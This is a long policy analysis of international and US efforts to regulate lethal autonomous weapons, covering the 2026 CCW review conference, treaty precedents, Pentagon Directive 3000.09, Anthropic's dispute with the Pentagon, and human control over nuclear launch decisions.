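Software of this kind is already in use, according to press reports. In 2023 The Guardian described Habsora, an Israeli system that proposes targets in Gaza. According to Sari, it reportedly checks, for example, whether a suspicious phone is at a particular address before alerting an analyst. As described, the system advises people, so the draft text would not cover it.

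The best-known claim about a weapon that finds its own targets comes from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in March 2020, and described the drones as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. That description does not show how the drones actually chose their targets. Sari adds that even if the account is accurate, it does not show that the drones developed and validated targets on board.

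The press has reported the use of AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and in the 2026 war in Iran and the Gulf, and has described them as semi-autonomous. It is fairly well established that armed forces in these wars have used AI. But "semi-autonomous" normally means that a person chose the target, so these reports do not establish that a weapon selected and attacked a target by itself. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) goes further and states that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets, but that is a general claim about what the weapons can do.

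A small difference in what happens can decide whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon. Suppose a pilot marks a tank on a screen, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone flies the last kilometre by itself. Under the June exclusion, this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the tank. If the drone loses that tank behind some trees and attacks another that matches the profile, it has selected a target itself. An investigator could not tell from the wreckage which had happened. The drone's records would show it, if the drone kept any, but the army that launched it would hold them.

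## Why the November 2026 conference did not open treaty negotiations, and the other routes

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's 128 parties had to decide what to do with the group's text at their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, a separate treaty under the CCW that covers one kind of weapon.

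On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. The parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week, as Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Russia had similarly refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's 2024 annual meeting unless the parties restricted observers, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

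### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Delegates drafted the new mandate behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the changes, and the table follows it. Its publisher, the Geneva group Lex International, is not neutral. It criticised the American, Russian, Indian and Israeli positions in September.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
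|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority backed this, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and the legal form were now in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
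| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The word "protocol" disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer settled whether anything would be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

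Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, the majority's concessions on Friday night were probably pointless, because they removed the word "protocol" but kept the reference to negotiations.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold and JURIST name both the United States and Russia, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia alone. The specific objections that Løvold reports from the last hours all came from Russia. But under a consensus rule, other opponents can stay quiet once one state has objected, so it is hard to know whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 text.

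### What the new mandate allows

The draft final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, according to JURIST. The group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". He said the next two years should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle called it "disappointing", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

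Earlier mandates give some support to the Swiss view. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they want the instrument itself. The group can therefore write a complete text, which its earlier mandates did not clearly allow.

The dispute over the verb may have mattered less than the delegates thought. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee, proposed by Russia, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding treaty. In 2007 the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate" a proposal on cluster munitions, but the talks collapsed in 2011 without a protocol. Losing the word "protocol" was probably more serious, because a state can now take part in the drafting for two years, weaken the text, and still object at the end to giving it any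 legal force.

### Counting the states in favour

Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one, so the count includes governments that are open to negotiating but may not be pushing for a treaty. If all 98 are CCW parties, they make up about three-quarters of the membership.

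Other counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's own monitoring team, found that 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, were willing to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, up from 46 states at the end of 2025. But they supported versions of the text from before the final session in September, when the group removed some of the provisions that treaty supporters valued most. The same team has recorded 130 states, including some outside the CCW, that have at some point supported a binding instrument in general.

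Support is less lopsided among the states most active in the talks. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often in the group's March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Many of the other supporters are unlikely to be able to build advanced autonomous weapons, although they could well be attacked with them.

### Positions of the main states

The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, and it has become more hostile to UN work on military AI. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

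Russia wants any discussion to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It insists on keeping the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto.

China's position is harder to classify. It has supported a ban in principle, but in a 2022 working paper it applied the idea only to "unacceptable" weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon would need several features together, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could learn to do things its makers did not expect. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China would give up almost nothing under the ban. Neither Løvold nor JURIST names China among the states that resisted a treaty in November.

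India and Israel opposed binding restrictions at the previous review conference, according to Fortune (2021). India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has argued that a treaty would be premature. Israel voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted to finish it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. The ICRC also wants binding rules, but the appeal it made with the UN in August does not call for a blanket ban, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

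### Whether existing law is enough

The Irish Times (2026) reported that Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient. They are right that the law of war applies to every weapon, but states disagree about what that law requires of a machine, as their dispute in September over predictability showed. If states agreed on this, a new treaty would be unnecessary.

The November drafts also count against this argument. By Thursday the proposed protocol would mainly have "clarified" or "codified" existing law, and Russia still refused to negotiate it. A government could honestly worry that a clumsy restatement would change the law or imply that anything left out is permitted, but a state with a veto is well placed to prevent bad drafting.

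### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

The United States has pointed to precision as a possible benefit of autonomous weapons, according to Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). This is plausible, since a drone does not panic or take revenge, and it can wait for a clearer view because it has no life of its own to protect. Software could also save lives if it recognises vehicles more accurately than a tired soldier does.

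However, fewer mistakes per strike can still mean more mistakes in total. Suppose an army's soldiers make 100 strikes and hit the wrong target in 10, while autonomous drones would hit the wrong target in only 5 of every 100. If the drones are so cheap that the army makes 300 strikes, the number of wrong hits rises from 10 to 15. Armies also publish very little data on either error rate, so outsiders cannot check whether drones make fewer mistakes per strike.

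The argument works best against a total ban, which neither the Geneva text nor the ICRC proposes. A government that trusts its weapon's accuracy should be willing to accept a rule requiring it to test that accuracy and report the results. The ban on targeting people is harder to defend against the argument. If machines ever became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, the ban could lead to more deaths, and its supporters would need an argument that does not depend on error rates.

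### Responsibility and dignity

Supporters of a treaty often say that nobody can hold a machine responsible. The law holds people and states responsible, but a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. A commander who launches a properly tested drone in good faith has probably committed no crime if it destroys a school bus. The same is true today when a guided bomb misses its target, but with an autonomous weapon the error may lie in the choice of target, which no person made.

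The state can still owe compensation if the attack broke the law. This argument therefore supports rules on record-keeping, investigation and a clear chain of command more than a ban. It would support a ban only on weapons so unpredictable that nobody could fairly be held responsible for them, and the Geneva text already prohibits their use.

The ICRC's ethical objection to autonomous weapons is partly about dignity, and it applies even to accurate ones. One of its experts said weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). At the General Assembly in 2023, a speaker argued that an algorithm could never determine what is ethical, even if it could determine what is legal (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*).

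One objection is that war is rarely dignified. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees the people it kills, and it is not clear that their deaths are more dignified than death by drone. But a person can recognise another person and decline to shoot when the law would allow it, which a machine cannot yet do. How much this matters is a moral question that testing a weapon cannot settle. Governments that accept the argument have good reason to ban anti-personnel systems however accurate they are, but it gives them little with which to persuade a government that doesn't.

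### Whether a ban would bind only the obedient

A ban could also leave law-abiding states worse off against enemies who ignore it. Jamming makes this worry more serious, because a drone that can choose its own target keeps working after it loses its radio link, unlike a remotely piloted one. But Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible and urged states to agree a treaty for that reason, Deen reports.

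A treaty would not stop an armed group from building a drone out of commercial parts, but it could make finished drones harder to buy if the states that manufacture them joined. Earlier weapons treaties offer some evidence of how much a ban affects those outside it.

### Blinding lasers: a ban before use

In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons, by consensus and before any army had widely deployed them. It prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, but not making or keeping them. Lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs remain legal, even if they blind someone by accident.

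The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the protocol on blinding lasers, and no army is known to have blinded soldiers with lasers on any significant scale. This makes the protocol the best precedent for a treaty that includes the major powers. It also weakens the claim that existing law makes specific rules unnecessary. The law of war already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but states disagreed about whether deliberate blinding counted until the protocol settled the question.

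Still, armies gave up little, because they had other ways to stop a soldier and kept every laser they really wanted. The Pentagon had programmes that could have produced blinding weapons, but it dropped its opposition to a ban shortly before the conference. Autonomous targeting is much more valuable to armed forces than blinding lasers, and some already rely on it for missile defence. Inspectors can also recognise a blinding laser by examining it, unlike a drone whose targets depend on its software.

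The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the closest match to the laser protocol, because it too would prohibit a narrow category and leave the rest of the technology alone. The CCW may not be able to adopt it. The Guardian reports that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. Its parties did add a protocol in 2003 on clearing explosives left behind after wars.

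### Landmines and cluster munitions: treaties without the major powers

The mine ban grew out of frustration with the CCW, whose parties agreed to only partial limits on mines in May 1996. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return within about a year to sign a complete ban, and they did. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

Even so, the treaty changed a good deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost ceased. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but have risen since with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. For years the United States also limited its own use of mines without joining, which suggests that a ban can influence outsiders. That influence was not reliable, however, as the United States sent anti-personnel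 mines to Ukraine in 2024.

The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, came about the same way. The CCW's 2006 review conference refused to open negotiations on a ban, so three months later Norway started what became the Oslo Process. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. It has more than 110 parties, and those that declared stockpiles have destroyed all of them, nearly 1.5 million munitions. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

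Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that opposes partial coverage of autonomous weapons, says states refused to leave some weapons unregulated when they dealt with mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. That is not quite right, because the mine ban omits anti-vehicle mines, and the cluster munitions treaty excludes munitions with fewer than ten heavy bomblets if each can detect and attack a single target and disable itself. The treaty's drafters accepted some autonomous targeting because they expected it to harm fewer civilians, so the precedent partly supports the American argument about precision.

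Both treaties have lost members since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. It and four other states later left the mine ban. These departures fit the objection that such treaties restrain only obedient states, because Russia had never joined either one. The treaties still achieved something, since a state that destroyed its stockpile has to pay for new weapons if it wants them back.

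Destroying weapons would achieve less under an autonomous weapons treaty than under a mine ban, because a government could delete targeting software and restore it from a copy in minutes, while a destroyed mine is gone permanently. The treaty's effect would depend more on training, procurement and exports, where a group of medium-sized arms producers could also make a difference without the major powers.

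### The General Assembly and the nuclear ban

A majority of states can also pursue a treaty through the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The negotiating conference could decide by vote, and in July 2017 it adopted the text by 122 votes to 1. The resulting Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties.

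The nuclear ban treaty has so far failed as disarmament. None of the nine nuclear-armed states helped negotiate it or has joined it, and none has dismantled a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons less legitimate over time, and some investors have stopped financing companies that make them. Autonomous weapons are more like landmines in that many more countries can build or buy them, so a treaty without the United States and Russia could still restrain a substantial share of the world's armies.

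The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025.

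The UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution urged the CCW to complete its text "with a view to future negotiation". In the latest vote, in October 2026, shortly before the review conference, 163 states were in favour (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

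These majorities are larger than the one that launched the nuclear talks, but none of the resolutions from 2023 to 2025 opened treaty negotiations. A government risks almost nothing by voting for more discussion, but an American ally could risk a lot by voting for a treaty conference without the United States. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban. The 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument would be more than enough to approve a conference if they all voted for it.

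Løvold thinks states that want rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Rauf is more cautious, and expects any equivalent of the Oslo Process to depend on what the group achieves in 2027 and 2028 and on whether treaty supporters have the political will to act. His caution seems wise, because campaigners have predicted negotiations outside the CCW before. After the 2021 conference failed, Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin them, Al Arabiya English reported, but five years later both were still asking the CCW for a mandate.

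Canada and Norway each acted within months of a disappointing result in Geneva. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until the end of 2028, and by then more of them may own weapons that a treaty would restrict.

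## Limits on autonomous weapons without a treaty: US policy, declarations and company terms

Until states agree on a treaty, the limits on autonomous weapons beyond the general law of war are those that armies, groups of willing governments and suppliers set for themselves. The best known is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy allows the military to develop and use autonomous weapons under certain conditions, though news reports often describe the directive as a ban.

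### What the directive demands

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A drone searching a ten-kilometre square for armoured vehicles to attack would therefore be autonomous, while a drone flying itself the last kilometre to a tank that a pilot had marked would be semi-autonomous.

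The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually and may leave the choice of each target to the machine. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of war.

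Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision should have cleared up this ambiguity. The complaint is fair, since an officer could not tell from the phrase alone whether a six-hour unsupervised search is too long. The surrounding duties are more useful. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and if it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it.

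Parts of the directive are firmer than the December 2025 version of the Geneva text, which said only that states "should" limit time and area. However, the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the Pentagon's head of research joining them for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A modified weapon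 must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what they approved.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only the tank its operator selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises it | No, because it is supervised local defence against equipment |
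| Supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed vessel from attacking drones | No, for a similar reason |
| Jammer that picks out and disables enemy drones without physical force | No, because it is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Drone that searches an area for any armoured vehicle | Yes |
| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people | Yes, even if a guard can override it |
| Mine, or software for cyberattacks | The directive does not apply |

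The exemptions from senior approval for autonomous weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An autonomous weapon that targets people therefore needs senior approval unless a previous approval already covers it. The ICRC also distinguishes between targeting people and targeting equipment, but it would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Exempt weapons must still meet the human judgment rule, pass tests and undergo legal review.

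The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause doesn't cover the human judgment rule, so it is narrower than the one in Homeland Security's AI directive. The defense secretary must also notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an unofficial copy of the law. Details can go in a classified annex.

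A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has autonomous weapons or is developing them. Congress is due to receive an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029. Without public figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

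Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its own rules on AI. The directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition. This is a reason to doubt that written principles are enough, though it does not prove that anyone fielded a weapon in breach of the directive.

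The directive also binds only the Defense Department, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which leaves a gap for software that only proposes targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon in its own right, which would require a new definition.

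### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and requires annual reviews after that. The memorandum also tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", and it rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject. It still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention the human judgment rule, so it neither protects the rule nor orders its removal.

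The deadline was 3 September, the day before the expert group adopted its text in Geneva. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The defense secretary must notify Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it, so some legislators could know of a revision the public has not seen. The 2023 version still applies unless the Pentagon has replaced it.

In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite. He argued that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. This argument could persuade people who care little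 about arms control, because he presents the safeguards as protection for American troops.

Regular revision is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly. But the Pentagon can loosen its own rule as easily as tighten it, and it now has more reason to want fast approvals. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command operating by October 2027. Its mission is to build large numbers of unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. If such drones receive new software every few weeks, someone will have to decide each time whether the change is substantial enough to need two more senior reviews.

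Congress could set the basic rules itself instead of leaving them to the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also define human judgment more closely, by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, and that the weapon record the data and logic used to select targets. Investigators could use those records to establish whether a drone attacked the tank its pilot had marked or chose a different one. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses.

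The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons, so it is not meant to hold them back. The office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States has also tried to spread its approach abroad. The State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Russia, China or India.

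The declaration's commitments resemble the directive's. States that endorse it should review military AI for legality, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, test it throughout its life, and train the people who rely on it, including to guard against automation bias. These states should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it applies to software that gives an officer a list of buildings to bomb. The Geneva definition mostly excludes such software.

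But the declaration prohibits no weapon and creates no legal duty. It doesn't provide for inspections or require reports, so each government that endorses it decides for itself whether it has complied. The United States already had most of these rules, so it had to change very little. The declaration may have had more effect in countries that had no policy on military AI, where officials could use it as a first draft.

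The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have followed a similar model with a wider group of governments. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, and the United States and China both supported its general call to action. About 60 states backed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

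Such texts are meant to build habits that could later become law. The REAIM record so far suggests that this isn't happening, at least for the two countries that matter most. A government that endorsed one summit's document can decline to endorse the next without withdrawing from anything or explaining itself, whereas the states that left the mine ban treaty at least had to give six months' notice.

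### Anthropic's two conditions

An AI company can try to limit military use of its models by contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected these conditions on 27 February 2026. Liang reports that Hegseth had ordered a new policy on 9 January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

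Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a public statement that month. He thought autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence and did not oppose them in principle, but he said current models were not reliable enough to run them. He was also concerned that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

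The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. The second argument is serious, because voters can remove a government but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that a tool will still work halfway through a war. Yet if the Pentagon had no interest in either use, the two conditions would barely have constrained it. The phrase "any lawful use" also gives weak protection against autonomous weapons, since no US law bans them and the Pentagon writes the policy that restrains them.

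Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a government can refuse to let a vendor set limits and still keep its own.

Besides ending the contract, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. It made two designations under different laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert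 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The security argument is plausible, but it applies to any supplier that can update its software, including one that sets no ethical conditions. It would more easily justify a rule barring all suppliers from making remote changes than a penalty for one of them.

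The June memorandum contains such a rule. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations says many people see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Companies can still refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but they will find it much harder to attach conditions to a sale.

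OpenAI, by contrast, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The wording it published allows all lawful uses but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment, which is not the same as control, so it is unclear how much this clause forbids.

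### Who could detect and punish a breach

| | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration | Supplier's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule | The Pentagon or the president; Congress by statute | Each state can stop following it at any time | Supplier and customer together, though either can refuse a new contract |
| Who can see a breach | The military, and Congress if the military reports it | Mainly the state that committed it | The customer, and the supplier if it has access |
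| What can follow | Discipline, or withdrawal of the weapon | Criticism from other states | Suspension or a lawsuit, with a risk of retaliation |

If an American drone kept searching after its time limit expired and destroyed a bus, that would breach the directive. Military investigators could discover the breach from the drone's records, if it kept any. The Pentagon could then ground the whole fleet, but no foreign government or supplier could force it to. It could also decide that the failure rate was acceptable, and the passengers' families could not use the directive to challenge that decision in court.

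Other states that endorsed the declaration could criticise the strike, but they would depend on the Pentagon to tell them what the software did. A supplier might not know that its model was on board, particularly if the drone operated on a classified network. Even if the supplier found out, the June memorandum is meant to stop it from switching the model off.

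## Human control over nuclear launch

The rule that a person must make the decision to launch nuclear weapons is one of the narrowest limits on military AI, and rival powers have endorsed it. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Their statement covers only that decision, which comes near the end of a longer process, and by then software may already have shaped what the leader believes is happening.

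### From sensor to launch

Armed forces call the network behind this process nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In simplified form, satellites and radars look for missiles, and a warning centre judges whether they have detected an attack. Advisers then brief the leader and present options. The leader decides, and crews authenticate the order and launch. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that, so the leader could have only a few minutes to decide.

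| Link | What AI could do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Combine satellite and radar data; track other states' launchers | An enemy corrupts the training data so that the software ignores a certain threat |
| Warning | Classify a heat signal as a missile or something harmless | It mistakes a harmless event for an attack |
| Advice | Estimate the enemy's aims and propose targets | A leader under pressure defers to it, or never sees an option it left out |
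| Decision | Order a launch | A machine starts a nuclear war |
| Launch | Check and transmit the order | A software fault alters the order or sends a false one |

The European Leadership Network (2025) found that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, are considering AI for their nuclear operations. Some of the uses under consideration could directly or indirectly affect a launch decision. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces telling Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission. He was talking about analysing large streams of data, so his statement doesn't establish that AI helps to judge whether an attack is under way.

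AI is hard to use in the warning link because it has so little data to learn from. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that a system can do well in simulations and still struggle in real operations. Even rare errors matter. If software checked 10,000 heat signals a day and wrongly called one in ten million a missile, it would raise a false alarm about every three years. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every alarm of such an attack so far has been false.

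A president would still control the launch decision in the sense of the 2024 statement even with six minutes to decide, a warning that the computer rates as highly reliable, and three options from a program. The statement also leaves out a danger that arises before any alarm and could exist even if people made every decision. Kimball argues that if AI makes it easier to find a country's missile launchers and submarines, that country may fear losing them and be tempted to fire first in a crisis.

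### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then reported four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable.

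Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report it to his superiors, and other people would have decided whether to retaliate. He reported that it was false. He later explained that a real American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

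Whatever Petrov did that night, the Soviet Union would have complied with the Biden–Xi statement. If he had reported an attack, human leaders would still have decided how to respond, but on the basis of a false warning.

The Petrov case is good evidence for having someone at the warning stage who can contradict the system and who knows things its sensors don't measure. Petrov's best argument came from how he expected the United States to start a war. A modern AI model could make the same argument if someone gave it the right information, so the case doesn't prove that only a person could have caught the error. It does support a second judgement that doesn't depend on the same sensor.

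The Petrov case is much weaker evidence that people are reliable. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even, and he thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. Much of the story comes from his own interviews. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that no launch decision could have rested on a single source of data, which would make Petrov one check among several. People can also cause false alarms. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system.

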